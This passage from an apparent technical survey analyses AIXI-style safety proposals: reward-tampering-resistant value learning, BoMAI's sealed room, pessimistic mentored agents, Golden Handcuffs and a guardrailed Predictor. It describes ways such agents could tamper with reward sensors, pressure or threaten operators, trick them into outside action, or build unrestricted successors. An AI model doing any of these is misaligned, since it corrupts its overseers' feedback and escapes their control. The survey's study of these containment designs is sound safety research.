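The rule for $P(u \mid h)$, which determines what counts as evidence about values, contains the substantive norm. It also creates a new opportunity for manipulation. Suppose a drone is bringing you a sandwich and thinks you are equally likely to want it at home or at work. Delivering it where you want it is worth 1 at home but only 0.5 at work, because the sandwich will be cold. The drone can expect 0.75 if it asks you and obeys, but 1 if it can pressure you into saying "home" and its rule treats whatever you say as conclusive.

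*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) shows when agents that learn their values have this kind of incentive, and describes an "indifferent" agent that never has it. Indifference removes the drone's reason to pressure you, but somebody still has to decide which of your statements the drone should believe.

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) have the agent treat the rewards it receives as evidence about the true utility function $u^*$, and try to maximise $u^*$ rather than the reward. A person with this utility function looks at the state of the world $s$ and sends the reward $u^*(s)$, but the agent may have tampered with the channel that carries it.

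Having the agent infer its utility function from rewards achieves nothing on its own. If the agent receives a reward of 1 in some state, it keeps only the utility functions that give that state a value of 1, so it takes a faked 1 as proof that the state is excellent. Everitt and Hutter proved that such an agent ranks actions exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

They solve this with a restriction on actions. Let $B(r \mid s)$ be the agent's probability of receiving reward $r$ in state $s$, and $C(r \mid s)$ its probability that $s$ is really worth $r$. The agent may take an action only if, for every reward and every state that might result,

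$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

Suppose the agent is certain that taping over a sensor will bring a reward of 1, but thinks there is only a 50% chance that the resulting state is worth 1. Then $B$ is 1 and $C$ is 0.5, so it isn't allowed to use the tape. If it thinks that cleaning has an 80% chance of earning 1 and an 80% chance of being worth 1, it is allowed to clean. Everitt and Hutter proved that among the permitted actions, the agent chooses by expected utility under its current beliefs about $u^*$, so it gains nothing from a faked reward. It can still learn, which they compare to looking in a fridge for milk, where you learn nothing about whether there is any by deciding to look, but you do by seeing it.

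An advantage of the restriction is that designers don't have to list every possible trick. But they do have to assign starting probabilities to the utility functions, and these must agree with the agent's predictions of honest rewards. Everitt and Hutter describe finding a robust way to do this as an open problem. Their analysis covers only a single action followed by a single reward. It also assumes that rewards are accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes, so an accidental reflection in front of a camera could still mislead the agent.

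Potapov and Rodionov's *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) extends AIXI so that rewards only start the learning of values. The young agent then tries to discover and adopt the values of the people and mature agents around it. Designers therefore have to decide whose values it should adopt and what to do when those values conflict.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal what people want

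Learning a person's values requires separating what they want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what they want, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions and includes all their biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

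Suppose Ann sets her alarm for six every evening and switches it off every morning. Several combinations explain this:

| Ann's planner | What Ann wants |
|---|---|
| Sensible, but weak-willed in the morning | To get up early |
| Perfectly rational from moment to moment | To do exactly what she does |
| Always picks the worst option | To avoid doing what she does |
| Acts the same whatever she wants | Nothing |

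All four predict the same behaviour, so more observation can't distinguish them. Even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, any reward function fits the behaviour when combined with a suitable planner. Without further assumptions, whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, some possible reward function makes the resulting loss at least half the worst possible loss.

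Preferring simple hypotheses, which is how AIXI usually resolves ambiguity, doesn't help here. Any combination that reproduces Ann's behaviour is also a description of that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest such description. The last three combinations in the table are barely longer than that minimum, while the sensible one also has to specify how, when and by how much Ann errs. If that takes 50 extra bits, the universal prior gives the sensible explanation about a quadrillion times less weight than the others. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also adds almost no length, so the prior barely distinguishes what Ann wants from its exact opposite.

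Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, the odd combinations are among the simplest and a reward is about as simple as its negative. The sensible combination could have the shortest program of all on a contrived reference machine, but they argue, without proof, that it is normally more complex. One reason is that a full account of someone's biases needs a lot of numerical detail, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price they will pay for chocolate or for wine. Another is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. When researchers asked what was rational in Allais's gambles, participants gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

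The result also applies to teaching by reward. Everitt and Hutter avoid it by assuming that the person always sends the true utility of the state, which amounts to assuming a planner that never errs. If a tired nurse sometimes rewards the wrong thing, the agent again has to decide which rewards express her values and which are mistakes.

Cross and colleagues cite the result as showing that nobody can infer preferences from behaviour alone. Yet people judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" that go beyond simplicity and could not have been learned from observation alone. One such assumption might be that Ann is usually right when she calls oversleeping a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, will be enough to infer preferences.

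They compare their result to Hume's point about "is" and "ought". An AGI with the universal prior could learn from conversation and books that Ann calls oversleeping a mistake, and could predict when she will say so again. But this will change what the AGI does for her only if its designers tell it that her verdict counts as evidence of what she wants.

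## Can caution and human guidance make an AIXI-style agent safe?

If designers can neither write down what people want nor trust an agent to infer it, they can still keep AIXI's way of learning and planning but restrict what the agent may do with it. Michael Cohen, who made the argument about the camera and the display, has co-written several proposals of this kind and one for a system that doesn't plan.

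### An agent with no use for the outside world

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. BoMAI works in episodes of limited length and plans only for the reward in the current episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and all its remaining steps give a reward of 0.

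Suppose 10 steps remain and honest work earns a reward of 0.7 per step. BoMAI could persuade the operator to leave and bribe a technician to fix its reward at 1 forever. AIXI might favor this plan, but BoMAI values it at 0 and honest work at 7. BoMAI cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the rewards it is designed to maximize.

BoMAI explores by handing whole episodes to a human mentor, who is not the operator. It is more likely to hand over an episode when it expects to learn more from it. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has a limited amount to learn, and the probability of a handover falls towards zero. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter proved that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, provided that its hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's true policy.

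The room alone doesn't make BoMAI safe, because BoMAI acts on what it believes about the room. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer's memory, two hypotheses fit BoMAI's experience equally well. Its reward could be the number the operator enters or the number stored in a particular memory cell. Under the second hypothesis, BoMAI might gain by tricking the operator into starting something outside the room that later alters the cell.

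Cohen and colleagues address this with a different prior. Each hypothesis has unlimited memory between episodes but a fixed number of memory cells during one, and each additional cell multiplies the hypothesis's weight by the same factor below 1. A hypothesis that tracks the outside world during an episode should need more cells than one that tracks only the room. If the factor is 0.1 and the difference is 20 cells, the one that tracks the outside world has $10^{20}$ times less weight.

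The safety theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate dangerous hypothesis needs more cells than the true world does. If so, a severe enough penalty can bring the probability that BoMAI will eventually plan only with harmless hypotheses as close to 1 as the designers want. The evidence for the assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that successful agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments, but this compares different tasks, while the assumption concerns rival hypotheses about one room.

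A severe penalty also slows learning, because it applies to the true hypothesis too. If the true hypothesis needs 1,000 cells and a false one needs 900, a penalty factor of 0.1 per cell gives the false one a $10^{100}$-fold advantage. BoMAI needs about 332 bits of evidence to overcome that.

The theorem doesn't cover the time before BoMAI settles on harmless hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to form elaborate plans. Their argument is informal, and a later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still has only informal claims about this period.

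BoMAI also has an incentive to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because operators who discover a mistake can ask for the best argument against the next proposal and become better judges. That seems too optimistic when people act on an answer before they can check it. A faulty drug design can harm patients long after the episode ends, and BoMAI has no incentive to prevent that harm.

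They are more concerned that BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. They answer that BoMAI can act outside the room only through the operator, so the operator could make the threat empty by doing nothing after leaving.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, do without the sealed room. Their agent ranks possible worlds by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a fraction $\beta$. It then plans for the worst of these:

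$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h)$$

where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of worlds it keeps. Maximin over all computable worlds gives no guidance, but leaving out the least probable ones makes it usable.

In the two-button example with a 5-bit trap, world 1 has a probability of about 73%, world 2 about 18% and the trap about 9%. AIXI tries button B if its lifetime is long enough. With $\beta = 0.95$, the pessimistic agent keeps all three worlds, and it never tries B on its own initiative because of the trap.

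The agent therefore needs a mentor to show it what it is too cautious to try. Before each action, it samples a possible world and a possible mentor policy from its beliefs, and calculates how much reward that policy would get in that world. The mentor takes over if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is 0. A mentor who knows it is in world 2 will press B and get a reward of 1, and from then on the agent can press B itself. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of asking for help falls to zero.

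Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be any event that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. Let $\mu_E$ be a world that matches the true one until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until $E$ happens, no observation favours the true world over $\mu_E$. If the agent keeps $\mu_E$ among its plausible worlds, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that it is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

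$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior probability of $\mu_E$. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior also relies on a world that punishes departures from past behaviour. There it is a defect, because it can keep an agent from doing anything useful, but here it provides the safety.

The theorem holds even if the designers can't describe $E$. But if $w(\mu_E)$ is one in a million, limiting the risk to 1% requires $1-\beta$ to be no more than one in 100 million. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first, so that the agent starts with more confidence in the true world and $\beta$ doesn't have to be so close to 1.

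Pessimism may also discourage reward tampering. In the magic-box example, a pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses uses the display hypothesis to evaluate covering the display, so it expects no reward for doing so. Honest work yields a reward of 0.7 under either hypothesis, so the agent has no reason to cover the display as a test, even if it considers the camera hypothesis much more likely. Cohen and Hutter make this argument only informally, and an accidental reflection could still count against the display hypothesis, which is the one that protects people.

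Another of their examples shows a limit of the safety theorem. A mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more often, whatever the value of $\beta$. An observer will therefore eventually be 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. Yet the theorem implies that if $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent is very unlikely to make the choice that first takes the observer past 99%. So in nearly every case, one of the mentor's own tosses must take the observer past that point. The agent can thus create a situation in which an ordinary action by the mentor completes an event that neither would have caused alone.

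### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, design a cautious agent that still maximises expected reward, as AIXI does. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is a large number, though the agent never receives it. With experience, the agent comes to expect good rewards in familiar situations but still believes that anything new might lead to $-L$. It is like an employee who is paid too well to risk leaving, because it has little to gain from change and a great deal to lose.

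Suppose $L = 100$ and familiar work earns a reward of 0.7 per step. A new scheme would earn 1 per step but has a probability $p$ of leading to the penalty forever, so its value is $1 - 101p$. The agent chooses the scheme only if $p$ is below about 0.3%.

If even the best plan looks bad, the agent gives up control. The *safety trigger* hands the next action to a mentor whenever the value of the best plan is −1 or less. With $L = 100$, if the best plan has a 2% chance of lasting penalty and otherwise pays 1, its value is

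$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times (-100) = -1.02$$

and a mentor takes over. If the risk were 1%, the value would be −0.01 and the agent would act for itself.

The *random trigger* provides exploration. At step $t$, unless a mentor is already in control, a randomly chosen one takes over with probability $t^{-1/3}$ for $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives approximately:

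| Step | Chance that a mentor takes over | Steps in control | Share of steps under a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 115 | 93% |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 | 4% |

The share of decisions that mentors make eventually falls to zero, but they would still be making a quarter of them at the billionth step, which the agent would take about 32 years to reach at one step per second. The safety trigger adds only a limited number of handovers. The expected number is at most about 7 million over the agent's whole life if $L = 100$, the discount factor is the same and the true world's program is 1,000 bits long.

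Ebtekar and Cohen measure performance by regret, meaning how far the agent falls short of the best mentor. They proved that regret over the first $T$ steps is at most of order $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$, for any $\epsilon$ above zero. The expected number of steps at which the agent is noticeably worse than the best mentor therefore grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$. If that number were exactly $T^{2/3}$, it would be 1% of the first million steps and 0.1% of the first billion. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has no such guarantee about how quickly it catches up.

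The constants in the bound are very large, however. Ebtekar and Cohen bound the sum of the squared shortfalls, which can't exceed $T$ because each shortfall is at most 1. One term of their bound is $6(L+1)^2 T^{2/3}$. With $L = 100$, this term alone exceeds $T$ until about $2.3 \times 10^{14}$ steps, or 7 million years at one step per second. The agent may learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

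The safety result again uses worlds in which a new event leads to disaster. Let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that can check whether $E$ has just happened. If

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $E$ or $L$, then the optimising part of the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does. Unlike the 2020 result, this is a certainty rather than a high probability, and the required $L$ doesn't depend on how complex the true world is.

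Each additional bit in $K(E)$ doubles the required penalty. An $L$ of 100 covers only events for which $K(E) + C$ is at most 6 bits, which is too few to describe anything of practical interest. For 100 bits, $L$ has to be about $10^{30}$, and a program that recognises harm to a patient in camera images might need millions of bits. For a fixed number of steps, the bound on regret grows faster than the square of $L$, so a penalty large enough to prevent complicated harms could make the performance guarantee useless. Blocking a simple step on the way to harm, such as the first use of a particular network connection, would need a much smaller penalty.

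Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several limitations. The agent isn't computable, and only experiments can show whether a practical version could be both safe and useful. It also can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so the rule that blocks new disasters may also block outcomes that require more skill than any mentor has. The mentors have to remain safe even when they take over after another policy's actions, and the coin example suggests that this is a demanding condition.

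The agent might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. The safety theorem would cover this case only if a short enough program could recognise the creation of a successor and no mentor had already created one.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI without a planner. This Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a prior and a fixed set of data. It receives no rewards, so it has no reward channel to seize. It can still forecast what other agents will do and what effects its own answers would have.

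The training data distinguish "someone claimed that X" from "X". This is meant to stop the Predictor from treating everything people write as true, or from adopting the goals they express. Training also never favours a Predictor because of what happens after it releases an answer. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can start a run that makes the bank fail. A system rewarded afterwards for accuracy would have a reason to make such forecasts, but the Predictor would not.

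A separate program, the guardrail, decides whether to release each answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the odds of a harmful event $H$ compared with giving no answer. If release would raise the probability of $H$ from 0.1% to 0.2%, the natural logarithm of the odds would rise by about 0.69. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 for this increase would withhold the answer.

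The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a Predictor that is dangerous even with the guardrail:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Bengio and colleagues group untrained Predictors by their score on the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply such a share. With invented values of $10^{-12}$ for $R_{\text{shell}}$ and 1,000 for $C_{\text{bad}}$, the probability is at most one in a billion.

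Bengio and colleagues point out that the inequality follows by simple algebra once we assume that the multiplier is limited. Their substantive argument is that both numbers are small, because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. This is unlikely to happen by chance, and training does not directly favour it. The argument is plausible, but they have not measured either number for a real system.

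The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse by people, or agents built on top of the Predictor. It also assumes that the ideal Bayesian answer is safe to act on when the guardrail is in place. If simulated agents could corrupt the chosen prior, as Christiano feared they could with Solomonoff's prior, then training the Predictor to match that answer more closely wouldn't help.

### Whose conduct counts as acceptable?

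The Predictor can learn that Ann calls oversleeping a mistake without adopting her view, and Bengio and colleagues don't claim that it would converge on moral truth. They leave people to define $H$, which they call a difficult normative question. They think a definition robust enough to withstand being optimised against would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their definition doesn't have to be that robust, because only the guardrail uses $H$ and the Predictor isn't trained to pursue or avoid it.

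The norms in the mentored designs come from the mentors, as we can see by changing only the mentors. If the mentors in Golden Handcuffs routinely lied to patients, all the theorems would still hold, but lying would no longer be unprecedented, so the agent might lie too. The universal prior makes the agent wary of anything new, whether good or bad, so curing a disease that no mentor has cured can seem as risky as releasing a poison that no mentor has released. The poison is unacceptable because careful people would never release it, and the designers rely on this when they choose the mentors.

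Setting the planning rule also involves a value judgment, because $\beta$ and $L$ determine how much benefit the agent gives up to avoid a possible disaster. A hospital with dying patients might reasonably accept more risk than a power station. In BoMAI, the operator's rewards determine what counts as a good answer, while the prior and the short episodes limit what the agent will do to earn those rewards.

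Learning values from mentors requires designers to separate what the mentors want from the mistakes they make. An agent that instead treats whatever its mentors do as permissible avoids this difficulty, but it treats their mistakes as permissible too. Adding mentors can make this worse, because Ebtekar and Cohen's design judges the agent's performance against the best mentor but lets the least careful one set the limit on its behaviour. If nine mentors never disconnect an alarm and the tenth does it once, the guarantee about unprecedented events no longer covers disconnecting it.

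A larger penalty gives some protection against a single lapse. If $L$ is 1,024 times the minimum for that event, the optimising part of the agent can't disconnect the alarm until the event has happened 37 times.

Mentors' past conduct also gives little guidance on questions they have never faced, such as who should get the first doses of a drug that only an AGI could design. If the situation is new enough to set off the safety trigger, the agent hands the decision to a mentor, who has no precedent to follow either.
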